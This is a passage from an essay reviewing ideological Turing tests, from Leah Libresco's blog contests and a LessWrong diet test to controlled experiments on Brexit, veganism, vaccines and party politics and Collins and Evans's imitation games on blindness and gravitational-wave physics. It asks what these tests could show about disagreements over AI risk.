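Libresco attributed the Christians' greater success as imitators to her questions, though Christians may instead have understood atheism better than atheists understood Christianity. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, a LessWrong post from February 2013, she wrote that the questions for atheists had been boring and their answers easy to guess. A commenter there added that atheism is barely more specific than "other", so an imitator has fewer details to get wrong.

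Judges also relied on poor clues. According to Libresco, one Catholic did well posing as an atheist because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would enjoy the webcomic SMBC. Caplan, who also voted, took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of real atheism. He thought entrants who focused on the problem of evil were probably Christians, because he had rarely heard atheists make much of it.

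### A convincing Christian and an unconvincing one

Libresco and Peter, another atheist, answered the same four questions while posing as Christians, so their imitations can be compared directly. Peter convinced only 23% of the Christian judges.

Asked for his best reason, Peter wrote in *[Turing] Christian Answer #1* that faith had given him solace and strength, and that the Bible offers sensible moral guidance. Libresco's answer, in *[Turing] Christian Answer #5* (2011), began with a childhood feeling of being somehow extraordinary. She wrote that she had always sensed that people fall short of what they ought to be, and that Christianity explained this and helped her fall short less often. She recommended the opening chapters of C. S. Lewis's *Mere Christianity* to anyone who did not share this intuition.

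Peter said that no evidence could end his belief, because faith does not rest on evidence. Libresco named three things that would end belief: proof that Jesus had not risen from the dead, the disappearance of Christianity, and the discovery that we live in a simulation.

The third question was why Christianity was more likely to be true than its rivals. Peter replied that nobody can know, that the Bible tells us not to judge other people's faith, and that most religions teach much the same principles. Libresco said little about other religions and instead argued, as a Catholic, against Protestants. She wrote that people who leave the Church withhold whatever wisdom they think they have found from those who stay. She admitted that Catholics quarrel constantly and have at times had rival popes.

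Peter said he looked up Bible passages in the King James Version, while his church study group used the New International Version. Libresco said Catholics do not read the Bible in isolation, and that she left disputes over a single letter in a Greek theological term to scholars.

In a post titled *Unequally Yoked* (2011), after Libresco's blog, a blogger found problems with the wording, theology and personal details in Peter's answers. According to the post, a Christian would probably say "our Lord and Savior" without repeating "our", and would have faith in God, not in "our fellow man". Most Christians think other religions are mistaken, and the real ones in the test tended to say what would make them doubt. Someone whose study group used the modern translation would be unlikely to use the King James version at home. However, the blogger already knew that Peter was an atheist, which makes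 small slips easier to find.

Peter's theology probably hurt him most. The Christian he played believed almost nothing that a kindly atheist would object to, and gave no reason for being a Christian rather than a Buddhist. Libresco's belonged to a particular church and disagreed with other Christians. Atheist judges were much less suspicious of Peter, and 48% believed him. He mentioned a study group and past struggles with his faith, but these personal details weren't enough to make him convincing. Other atheists used such details successfully, according to the same blogger, who thought accounts of worship worked well and were easy to fake.

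Libresco had become a Catholic by the time she described the tests on LessWrong. She may already have been closer to Christianity in 2011 than the other atheists were, so her success is weak evidence of how well a settled opponent could do.

Among the false atheists, Kat's success and Nathan's failure are harder to explain. Nathan, a Christian, convinced only 25% of the atheist judges, although he and Kat used much the same arguments. Both said that there was no good evidence for God, that science had made God unnecessary, and that religion survived largely because it was useful for enforcing morality.

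They differed more on morality itself. Kat's atheist followed Kant and judged an act by whether everyone could act on the same principle and whether it treated people as more than means to an end. Nathan's atheist, in *[Turing] Atheist Answer #2*, said he was "not too different from the Christians" and respected Jesus as a moral teacher. He then admitted that he could not tell an amoral person why they should be good, whereas a Christian could. Vote totals do not show the judges' reasons, but this concession may well have hurt Nathan, since it matches the common Christian argument that atheists have no foundation for morality.

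### Harder questions and doubtful baselines

Libresco wrote stranger questions the next year, including one in *[Turing 2012] Atheist Answer #12* (2012) about when entrants had followed their philosophical or theological system against their intuitions. The answers were more varied, and some atheists accused each other of being fakes. *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012) reports that this time real Christians took the top three places in the Christian round, with 88%, 86% and 85%. The best two atheists convinced 68% and 60% of the Christian judges. Libresco counted only these two as successful, since the next atheist convinced 38%.

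In 2013 the questions covered polyamory, euthanasia and the literary genre that best matched the entrant's beliefs. *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) ranks the 11 entries in the atheist round by the share of atheist judges who called them "very likely atheist". Two Catholic bloggers came first, with 42% and 36%, ahead of all five real atheists, the best of whom got 28%. The remaining Christians came last, so the harder questions evidently separated strong imitators from weak ones.

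People who wrote about their real views did badly in every year. In 2011 a real atheist, Michael, opened *[Turing] Atheist Answer #5* with Empedocles's experiments on air 2,500 years ago, and only 36% of atheists believed him. Two real Christians scored 35% and 21% in 2012, and Libresco wondered whether this was because her Christian readers were fairly conservative. In a test on social justice run by the blogger Ozy, the runner-up, a supporter of social justice, reports in *Intellectual Turing Test Results* that 75% of readers took his sincere entry for an opponent's. It tied for the least believed of the entries by real supporters. He suspected he had written it too hastily and too briefly.

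Such results may tempt people who really hold a view to write what they think the judges expect. A commenter on Libresco's LessWrong post mentioned a liberal Christian whose honest answers had scored badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. The commenter argued that she would have done better by writing what a typical Christian believes. But if real Christians do this, an atheist only has to match a Christian's impression of a stereotypical Christian, which is easier than matching a real one. Libresco replied that she had told entrants to be honest. The commenter answered that honest entrants can still choose what to emphasize, since he could truthfully stress either his dislike of scholastic philosophy or his love of C. S. Lewis. He suggested comparing the entries with answers from Christians who did not know they were taking part in a test.

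The same commenter was most confident about an entry that contained the phrase "when I was in seminary", because he didn't expect an atheist to dare to impersonate a priest. Its author was a Christian. Someone else proposed banning such claims, while a third person thought that inventing a convincing character was the whole point. A ban would make more sense if the aim is to measure understanding, because anyone can falsely claim to have attended a seminary. In a test on AI risk, a participant could just as easily invent a career as an engineer.

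### Vegetarians and omnivores

In August 2015 the LessWrong user Raelifin organised a test on diet. *Vegetarianism Ideological Turing Test!* explained that the subject divided a local discussion group fairly evenly. Entrants answered one set of questions as omnivores and another as vegetarians. The omnivore questions covered the health and environmental effects of eating meat, factory farming, which animals it would be wrong to eat, and whether the entrant would still seek out meat if all their friends were vegetarian. The vegetarian questions covered lab-grown meat, whether eating meat is natural, whether people's diets are anyone else's business, and the health risks of meat.

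*Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* describes a test in which coin flips decided which diet each entry would represent and whether it would be genuine. Judges gave the probability that each entry was genuine, in steps of ten percentage points. The test had 13 entries and 53 judges, 43 from LessWrong and ten from the local group.

The judges were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. On average, they gave imitations a 59% probability of being genuine and genuine entries 55%. Vegetarian judges did no better than omnivores, even on vegetarian entries. The best judge got ten of 12 right and put another at 50%, but at least one of 53 people would probably do about that well by luck. Most judges were overconfident. Under Raelifin's scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, answering 50% throughout would have scored zero, and only eight judges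 scored higher.

No imitation had an average below 49%, so Raelifin declared that every imitator had passed. The imitators may all have been excellent, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a bad imitation.

The topic was also unusually easy. One judge observed that changing one or two opinions, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters, can turn an omnivore into a vegetarian, so a thoughtful person can easily imagine holding the other view. Another commenter pointed out that omnivores have no shared position to defend beyond finding the arguments for vegetarianism unconvincing.

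### Few entrants and familiar readers

Libresco had over a thousand atheist judges in 2011, partly because the popular blogger Andrew Sullivan had linked to her test. That made each entry's score precise, but only eight Christians pretended to be atheists. Without Kat, their average falls from 62% to 57%, almost the same as the real atheists' 56%. In the Christian round, two atheists, Peter and Michael, account for the whole gap between real and false Christians. The other four atheists averaged 62%, against 59% for the real Christians. These tests therefore cannot show that either side is generally better at imitating the other.

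The judges were not a random sample either. In 2012 Libresco gave each entry its own survey, and *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) reports that participation fell sharply as readers tired. Turnout in each round also depended on which bloggers had promoted it. People who doubt their own judgment may drop out first. One LessWrong member recalled agonising over a few entries in a similar test on Facebook and then giving up.

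Entrants and judges from one forum may also share habits that outsiders lack. A judge in the diet test joked that vegetarians on LessWrong want to destroy natural habitats so that wild animals cannot suffer, and said that anything he had learned about spotting them would not help much elsewhere. An AI risk optimist who posts on LessWrong may differ just as much from an optimist at an engineering firm, so a pessimist could learn to pass for an optimist on the forum without being able to pass for one at the firm.

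Self-selection is probably the most important limit on using these tests to distinguish insight from entrenchment. Libresco's entrants volunteered to explain their opponents' beliefs in public, and some had a lot of practice. One Christian in *[Turing 2013] Answer Key* (2013) had just finished a master's degree in theology and had learned to defend her faith by arguing with atheist friends. People who have stopped listening to the other side are less likely to volunteer, so a high pass rate among volunteers would be weak evidence about the rest of their camp.

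## Controlled experiments in which people imitate their opponents

Researchers have since tried the test on paid members of the public, who were probably less keen than Libresco's volunteers to explain what their opponents believe. These experiments involve hundreds of imitators, whereas the bloggers' tests had a handful. The study of veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines by Brand and colleagues is the most useful on immersion, because the researchers asked the imitators how often they read about the subject and discussed it with people who disagreed.

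### Three reasons from the other side

Brand and colleagues asked their 600 writers, 100 on each side of each dispute, to give three reasons for their own side's view and three for the other side's. Another 1,200 people, 200 on each side, rated how much they agreed with these reasons, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each reason had ten raters from each side, who did not know which side its writer was on.

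An argument, however strong, would earn credit only if ordinary vegans or Brexit supporters agreed with it, so nobody had to judge whether it was good. The researchers assumed that the reasons people give for any position vary in quality, and they wanted to credit writers for knowing those reasons, not for building the best possible case.

Before showing the reasons to the raters, the researchers put them all into the first person and removed the sarcastic or insulting remarks about opponents that many writers had included. One had written of vaccine refusers, "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic". The raters saw "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me."

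This editing let raters judge the reasons on their content. It was also fair to the writers, who had been asked what an opponent might say and were not trying to deceive anyone. But in Caplan's chat room, a stray "they" or a sneer would give an imitator away. The results therefore show how well people knew their opponents' reasons, but probably overstate how many could have passed as opponents.

### Two rules for passing

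The researchers set two pass marks before collecting data. Under the *absolute* rule, an imitator's reason passed if a rater who held the position marked "Agree" or "Strongly Agree" (6 or 7). Under the *relative* rule, the pass mark depended on how people rated reasons from their own side. For vegans posing as non-vegans, it was the average rating that non-vegans gave to real non-vegans' reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

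Vegans passed 32% of the time under the absolute rule and 71% under the relative rule. The gap arose because non-vegans were lukewarm about their own side's reasons, rating reasons against veganism 4.49 on average, slightly below the 4.55 they gave to reasons in favour. Since 4.49 rounds to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", a vegan's imitation could pass the relative rule without persuading anyone. To pass the absolute rule, it needed much more agreement than real non-vegans' reasons usually received.

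Vegans, in contrast, rated real vegans' reasons 6.00 on average. The pass mark for non-vegans posing as vegans was therefore 6 under both rules, and they passed 71% of the time. The absolute rule alone would make non-vegans seem to understand vegans far better than vegans understand non-vegans.

The table shows both pass rates for all six groups and the average ratings people gave to real and imitated reasons for their own position.

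| Imitators | Absolute rule | Relative rule | Real reasons | Imitated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans posing as non-vegans | 32% | 71% | 4.49 | 4.46 |
| Non-vegans posing as vegans | 71% | 71% | 6.00 | 5.81 |
| Vaccine opponents posing as supporters | 54% | 54% | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| Vaccine supporters posing as opponents | 49% | 54% | 5.57 | 5.00 |
| Leavers posing as Remainers | 46% | 64% | 5.12 | 4.88 |
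| Remainers posing as Leavers | 44% | 66% | 5.23 | 4.97 |

The relative rule is fairer, but rounding makes it crude. If non-vegans had rated their own side's reasons 4.51 instead of 4.49, the pass mark would have been 5, and fewer of the vegans' imitations would probably have passed. The fourth row is also odd, because 5.57 rounds to 6 and so the two rules should have given vaccine supporters the same pass rate.

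The average ratings don't depend on where the pass mark is set. Imitated reasons scored lower than real ones in all six groups, but the gap was only 0.03 points for vegans and about a quarter of a point for both sides of the Brexit dispute. It was largest for vaccines, at 0.57 points for supporters and 0.75 for opponents.

Each pass rate is the share of reasons that passed, so we cannot conclude that 71% of vegans would pass a test. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the rates are a surprising success or a surprising failure. To decide, we would need to know how often real reasons meet the same standard. The imitators' rate of 54% would be excellent if 55% of vaccine supporters' own reasons met it, but poor if 80% did.

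After allowing for differences between individual writers, raters and reasons, the researchers found no evidence that either side of any dispute was better at imitation, except that non-vegans did better than vegans under the absolute rule. Like one of Caplan's readers, they had thought that minorities, here vegans and vaccine refusers, might do better because they hear the majority's views so often.

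A test on AI risk could easily have the same problem as the veganism test. Optimists who simply find the case for catastrophe unconvincing may be as lukewarm about each other's arguments as non-vegans were. An absolute pass mark would then make pessimists look ignorant of arguments that optimists themselves barely endorse.

### Passing and kinder views of opponents

Before writing their reasons, participants in the veganism and Brexit groups said whether they thought their opponents had good reasons, and whether they thought those opponents were ignorant, irrational or immoral. Participants whose imitations passed thought better of their opponents. The difference was small on Brexit, where 41% of those who passed rejected the claim that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute rule rejected the claim that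 their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed.

The large difference on veganism is probably a side effect of the absolute rule, because it shrinks to 58% versus 56% under the relative rule. Under the absolute rule, 71% of non-vegans and 32% of vegans passed. If the two groups were equally large, about 69% of the passes came from non-vegans and about 70% of the failures came from vegans. Vegans probably think non-vegans immoral more often than the reverse, since many object to eating animals on moral grounds. Passing would then predict a kinder view of opponents even if passing and kindness were unrelated within each camp.

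Brand and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the remaining differences of two or three percentage points. Charitable people may try harder to find good reasons for the other side, or people who know the other side's reasons may be slower to condemn it. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) found that arguing for the other side can shift people's views, but this cannot explain the differences because Brand's participants rated their opponents before writing anything.

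The researchers treat these kinder judgments as a sign of open-mindedness, but an AI risk pessimist could think optimists are decent people with good reasons and still never reconsider their own view.

### Whether reading and discussion helped

Brand and colleagues also predicted that people who spent more time on a subject would be better at imitating their opponents. They asked participants how often they researched the subject, for instance by reading articles, watching documentaries or listening to podcasts, and how often they discussed it with people who disagreed. They compared people who did so at least most months with everyone else.

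The results are in log-odds, where zero means no difference and −0.69 means people who often researched or discussed the topic had half the odds of passing. The table gives 89% credible intervals, which have an 89% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Topic | Frequent research | Frequent discussion with opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit | −0.50 to 0.01 | −0.75 to 0.13 |
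| Covid-19 vaccines | −0.21 to 0.39 | −0.62 to −0.03 |
| Veganism (relative rule) | −0.42 to 0.09 | −0.39 to 0.25 |
| Veganism (absolute rule) | −0.87 to −0.36 | −0.74 to −0.12 |

Neither kind of exposure predicted success on any topic, contrary to the prediction the researchers had preregistered before collecting the data. Five of the six intervals in the first three rows are centred below zero, so if anything, people who often researched or discussed a topic did slightly worse.

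The interval for discussing vaccines with opponents lies entirely below zero. It implies that frequent discussers had between 54% and 97% of other people's odds of passing, so the effect could be substantial or almost nothing. The researchers had decided to treat any interval that excludes zero as a sign of a strong effect. But the first three rows contain six intervals. If exposure made no difference and the intervals were independent, the chance that at least one would exclude zero would be about 50% (1 − 0.89⁶), so this single result is weak evidence that discussion does harm.

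For veganism, frequent research and frequent discussion both predicted failure under the absolute rule, and these effects look much stronger. The researchers suggest that people may have studied veganism so much that they could no longer relate to reasons for the opposite position. But they also point out that vegans discuss veganism more than non-vegans do. Vegans did badly under the absolute rule because of how non-vegans rate things, so frequent discussers would have done badly too, regardless of what they learned from discussion. Neither effect clearly appears under the relative rule, which supports this second explanation. Comparing vegans who often discuss the subject with vegans who rarely do would help show which explanation is right.

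Brand and colleagues offer two more general explanations for why exposure did not help. People who spend a lot of time on an issue may become more polarised or isolated from their opponents, depending on what they read and whom they talk to. Alternatively, the questions may have measured exposure badly, because people misremember how they spend their time or because time spent does not reflect the quality or variety of the arguments they met.

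The second explanation is plausible. The researchers developed their test because they distrust self-reports of open-mindedness, yet they relied on self-reports to measure exposure. Their question about research also did not ask which side's material people read. A vegan who watches a documentary about slaughterhouses every month counts as a frequent researcher but may never have heard a serious argument for eating meat. Random errors in people's answers would tend to hide a real benefit of exposure, but would not by themselves make exposure look harmful.

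Reading about Brexit once a month is also far from immersion. The researchers did not ask how many years people had spent on the subject, and their cut-off put monthly readers in the same group as anyone who worked on it full-time. They also did not test people who had lived or worked among their opponents for years, as other researchers have done with a different kind of imitation game. Their results are evidence against the idea that people automatically learn the other side's reasons by following a dispute, but they provide little evidence about someone who has spent ten years on the arguments about AI risk.

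Even if more exposure had clearly made people worse at imitating their opponents, this would have shown only that they knew less about their opponents' reasons or were less able to express them acceptably, not that they were entrenched in their own views.

### Posing as a Democrat or a Republican

People who know their opponents' reasons may still be unable to pass for one of them. Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024) tested this with American party politics in the preprint *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Their data are from 2019, before participants could have used ChatGPT to write their entries.

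The researchers recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans and told each to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the party at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend. They promised a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct answers. The researchers excluded statements that were unintelligible, copied from the internet or written for the wrong party, but unlike Brand and colleagues, they did not report removing insults.

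Democrats could not tell real Democrats from Republicans who were pretending, and Republicans did no better with their own party. Readers also found the fake statements just as partisan as the real ones. They were no better at judging statements of their own party's views than of the other's. This is surprising because Caplan's rule that judges should hold the view being imitated assumes they will recognise it better.

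Counting how many real statements a reader accepts would be misleading, because someone who believes everything will accept them all. The researchers therefore used a measure called *d-prime*. Let *H* be the share of real statements that a reader calls real and *F* the share of fake statements that the same reader calls real. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a *z* of 0, 70% has a *z* of 0.52, and 30% has a *z* of −0.52.

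Suppose Ann and Ben both call 70% of the real statements real. Ann calls only 30% of the fake ones real, so her *d′* is 0.52 − (−0.52), or 1.04. Ben calls 70% of the fake ones real too, so his *d′* is zero, because he accepts most statements as real whether or not they are. If half the statements are fake, Ann is right 70% of the time and Ben 50%.

Like Ben, the readers in the experiment had a *d′* close to zero for every kind of statement, largely because they called too many statements real. Democrats were more suspicious of statements attributed to Republicans, genuine or not, while Republicans trusted both parties' statements about equally. Pooling the votes in Leah Libresco's first test gives a similarly low *d′* of about 0.25 for Christian judges on the Christian entries and about −0.15 for atheist judges on the atheist entries. Judges in these tests generally seem to be poor at detecting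 impostors.

Confidence didn't predict accuracy either. Readers felt surer when they thought a statement was real, whether or not they were right. Writers correctly estimated, on average, what share of readers would believe them, but their individual estimates were almost unrelated to how well their own statements did. A person's claim that they could easily pass for an opponent is therefore weak evidence that they could.

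The researchers expected strong partisans to do worse, since they might see the other side as a caricature. But the strength of people's party attachment did not affect how well they wrote or judged statements. Living among political opponents also made little difference, as no personal characteristic the researchers examined changed performance by more than five percentage points. This agrees with Brand and colleagues' finding that more contact with opponents did not make people better imitators. The result for strong partisans is a reason not to use such a test to detect entrenchment, because if they are more often entrenched than mild partisans, their entrenchment did not show in what they wrote.

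### What the judges missed

In the LessWrong test on diet, nobody could tell whether the imitators were excellent or the judges were poor. Mastroianni and colleagues looked for an answer by giving the same statements to computer models. Several did no better than chance, but a version of lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful clues, was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were evenly balanced, its *d′* was about 1, the same as Ann's. A later version that also used BERT, an early language model, did better.

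The real and fake statements therefore differed, and human readers missed the difference. This doesn't prove that the imitators misunderstood their opponents. A model can learn from small differences in length or word choice, such as those that arise because people tend to ramble when they describe their own lives. One person who tried an online version of the test recognised a real statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. Such details may show that a writer is sincere, but they aren't evidence of how well an impostor understands the party.

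Another reader objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", that a paragraph is not very different, and that judges should be able to ask questions, as they can in Caplan's chat room. Mastroianni and colleagues had considered allowing questions, and also asking for 1,000 words. They thought either change might expose more impostors, but that genuine partisans might also look suspicious under questioning or struggle to write convincingly at that length.

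They concluded that both parties seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. Other research appears to contradict this. In one study in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 partisans reported their own attitudes to environmentally friendly consumption and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about one and a half standard deviations, enough to mistake moderate supporters for opponents. Republicans misjudged Democrats by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

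Mastroianni and colleagues criticized studies like this because people may exaggerate their opponents' views to express dislike, and because researchers can choose questions on which misunderstandings are likely. Even if neither problem affected this study, the two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks are different. An imitator has to portray one believable Republican, while someone guessing the typical answer has to know what Republicans think on average. A Democrat who wrongly believes that most Republicans oppose green products can still write a convincing statement about taxes and abortion.

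The same could happen with AI risk. A pessimist might write convincingly as an optimist who thinks all worry about AI is nonsense, without knowing that most people in Field's survey did not think so. Some optimists do talk that way, so other optimists might well take the statement as genuine, but the pessimist would still be wrong about most optimists.

### Why imitators of views on Obamacare did badly

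Mike Yeomans came to a gloomier conclusion in *The straw man effect* (2022). He asked people on both sides of the debate over Obamacare, the American health-insurance law passed under President Obama, to play a political imitation game in which they described the most common arguments for and against the law. He paid them according to how well they played, and used language-processing software to compare their imitations with the arguments of people who really held each view. Participants had a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' arguments and were also poor at telling real arguments from imitations.

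Despite the paper's title, the imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments, whereas a straw man is usually a caricature that is easy to attack. An AI risk optimist might also understate the opposing view by writing as a pessimist who wants more research and sensible regulation, when many pessimists think companies should stop building more powerful systems.

Yeomans also found that politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments but no better at describing the other side's. One possible explanation is that sophistication comes from following politics closely, and that people who do so learn mainly about their own side. The result also fits Brand and colleagues' finding that reading about a subject did not help. However, sophistication is not the same as time spent on a subject, and neither study tracked people as they became more immersed.

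These experiments reached different conclusions partly because they used different standards for passing. Yeomans and Mastroianni's team both found that people were bad at telling real arguments from fake ones and that software could detect differences. Mastroianni's team called this a pass because human readers were fooled, while Yeomans called it a failure because the imitations differed from real arguments. The Democrats and Republicans would not have passed so easily if the test had used the regression model instead of human readers.

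The tasks may have differed in difficulty too. Brand and colleagues accepted any reason that raters agreed with, however rare, whereas Yeomans asked for the most common arguments, so his participants had to know what opponents tend to say. Brand and colleagues' editing also removed tell-tale signs of hostility. The subject may also matter, since it is easier to say why someone might be a Republican than to describe the usual objections to a complicated law. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because of the choice of issue, or because the other two experiments asked for lists of arguments while theirs asked for a whole statement. But the format cannot explain why Brand and colleagues' participants did better than Yeomans's, since both groups supplied arguments. Payment probably doesn't explain it either, because Yeomans rewarded good imitations and still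 got poor ones, while Brand and colleagues paid a flat £1.75.

These experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference matters. Researchers could find out by collecting one set of imitations and judging it by agreement ratings, readers' guesses and a statistical comparison with real arguments. If the imitations did well on the first two and badly on the third, the experiments' results differ mainly because they define a pass differently.

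### From the public to experts

The pass rates in these experiments probably do not apply to experts who disagree about AI. Mastroianni and colleagues think their imitators did well partly because Americans hear about Democrats and Republicans all the time, and everybody knows which party supports abortion. People cannot reproduce arguments they have never encountered, and the arguments about AI risk are much less familiar, even among people who work in machine learning. Most of those in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

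Someone who knows the opposing view only in summary can easily write a short statement of it that passes. A pessimist could list the optimists' usual objections, and many optimists would agree with all of them. But the pessimist might still not know why an optimist thinks training will not give a system goals, or how that optimist would answer a pessimist's reply. LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* describes passing as a sign that a person understands the opposing ideology "on a deep level", but passing with a short statement is too easy to show that.

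Who supplies the genuine statements also matters. A writer for UnHerd said that if Caplan had not limited his test to people with doctorates, he could easily have found many who do not understand their own side's arguments, let alone their opponents'. An imitator compared with such people needs to know very little. If the genuine statements came from researchers who had worked on the subject for years, an imitator would have to match their detail and answer their objections, and the pass rate might be much lower.

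Exposure may also matter more among experts. Most people in Britain had heard the main reasons for and against Brexit without trying, so those who read about it every month may have had little left to learn. In a technical dispute, reading and argument may be the only ways to learn the other side's reasons. The lack of benefit in Brand and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that people learn nothing about their opponents from years of work on AI risk. To test that, researchers would need to record what people had read and whom they had worked with, instead of asking how often they thought about the subject.

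## Imitation games on whether immersion teaches a group's way of talking

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have tested people who spent years among a group they did not belong to. They began in 2004, seven years before Caplan proposed his test. They mostly compared people who differ in experience, such as the blind and the sighted, rather than people who disagree.

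### Fluency without practice

From the mid-1990s, Collins spent about ten years travelling to the conferences of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their calculations, build their apparatus or contribute to their papers, but he found he could discuss the physics with them over lunch much as they discussed it with each other. He called this *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in a specialist community's language, gained through long conversation with its members, without the ability to do their work.

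In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) explain how this could happen. A group's language comes from what its members do, so there would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis. But one person can learn the language from the players without playing. Collins and Evans mention Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, spoke fluently about a world she could hardly act in. They admit that Sacks was writing for another purpose and that his account is not reliable evidence.

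On this theory, much of what a newcomer learns is *tacit knowledge*, which members pick up from each other without stating it. It isn't in textbooks, so even a clever, well-read outsider will lack it. An outsider who talks with members for long enough will absorb it, and should then be able to answer their questions as a member would. Collins and Evans's boldest version of this claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, is that such an outsider could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language.

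They acknowledge that the hypothesis is hard to test. Researchers have to show that a person who fails had every opportunity to learn the language, and that a person who passes learned it only from talk.

### Blindness, colour and perfect pitch

In their basic game, a judge makes up questions, usually six to eight, and types them to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's own group and one who is pretending to. The judge then compares the answers. This is close to Caplan's chat room, but with one genuine member instead of five.

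Blind people spend their lives talking to sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone blind. The theory therefore predicts that blind people will pose as sighted better than sighted people pose as blind. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports that they did, by 86% to 13%, although he says there were few participants. Collins and Evans had expected this case to be hard enough to refute the strong hypothesis and were surprised when it did not.

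They also tested colour-blind people, who hear others talk about colour all their lives, and people with perfect pitch, who can name a note without hearing another for comparison. People with perfect pitch live among people who lack it, so they should be the better imitators. Collins leaves readers to work out who did best in these two comparisons. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that, overall, people well versed in a group's language were indistinguishable from its full members, while people who were not well versed in it could be identified.

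In the perfect-pitch comparison, the favoured imitators have an extra ability, whereas blind and colour-blind people lack one, so what the imitators can perceive cannot by itself explain the pattern. But in all three cases the favoured imitators belong to a minority and pose as members of the majority, and the majority may be easier to imitate. For example, a sighted person's account of crossing a road contains few details that an impostor could get wrong.

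In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran another imitation game on blindness using this task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy junction, once as themselves and once posing as members of the other group. The researchers showed 221 judges all 32 descriptions, one at a time, and asked whether each was genuine. The judges could not ask questions. They included 39 sighted specialists who had taught blind people to get about safely for an average of 13 years.

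The table gives each group's *d′*, where zero again means that judges did no better than guessing.

| Judges | Sighted people posing as blind | Blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were good at spotting sighted impostors, as Collins and Evans would expect. But ordinary sighted judges also spotted blind impostors more often than chance, contrary to Arsal and colleagues' prediction. Across all judges, sighted impostors were somewhat easier to detect than blind ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. The sighted impostors' descriptions also averaged 184 words, compared with 338 for those of genuine blind people, a giveaway that had little to do with tacit knowledge.

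These results support Caplan's rule about judges better than the political experiments did. Blind judges and ordinary sighted judges were each best at recognising people who posed as one of them, unlike the Democrats and Republicans in those experiments. The specialists are the closest match to someone who has spent a decade among people unlike themselves. They scored between the blind judges and the other sighted judges at detecting sighted people posing as blind, but their lead over the other sighted judges was not statistically significant. The specialists only judged, so their scores don't show how well they could have posed as blind.

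Arsal and colleagues also criticise the statistics of the original blindness game. Some people played several roles, and the analysis treated their results as independent even though they might have learned something as contestants that they then used as judges.

### Larger games

In 2011 Collins and Evans received a European grant of about €2.3 million to run the games across several countries. They played about 200 games at a time on subjects such as religion and sexuality, and treated a high pass rate as a sign that the mainstream population understood a minority. Collins reports in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that white South Africans understood black South Africans much better than the reverse, but he gives no figures. He notes that others had argued the opposite about the United States, and suggests that changing power relations may be the reason. If so, the amount of contact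 between two groups is not enough to predict which will understand the other better, because one group may need to pay more attention to the other.

Games about men and women also suggest that a lifetime of ordinary contact does not make people perfect imitators. In the late 1980s Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at detecting men who posed as women. With a more refined version of the game, he and Evans found that judges of both sexes could identify impostors more often than chance. Collins and Evans accept that men and women imitate each other imperfectly, because they think interactional expertise comes in degrees.

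### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also took the test himself, as described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

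The organisers had banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones such as who had supervised the contestant's doctorate, and edited out signs of style. Like Brand and colleagues' editing, these choices made the game a test of content and made it easier for an impostor. The game also compared Collins with only one physicist, whose answers may not have been typical.

In 2015, after several years of attending only about one meeting a year, Collins arranged a more demanding test with eight new questions, such as what noise a detector would escape by being underground. He answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total was 32. The table gives the average totals.

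| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Collins came close to the specialists, while scientists with far more training in physics did little better than the social scientists. The markers in the last column could hardly tell the participants apart, which is further evidence that outsiders make poor judges. But the groups were tiny, and Collins designed the test and reported on his own performance. A physicist from another university who marked the answers later scored him lower than the specialists, at 19 to their 25. Collins suspects that style played a part.

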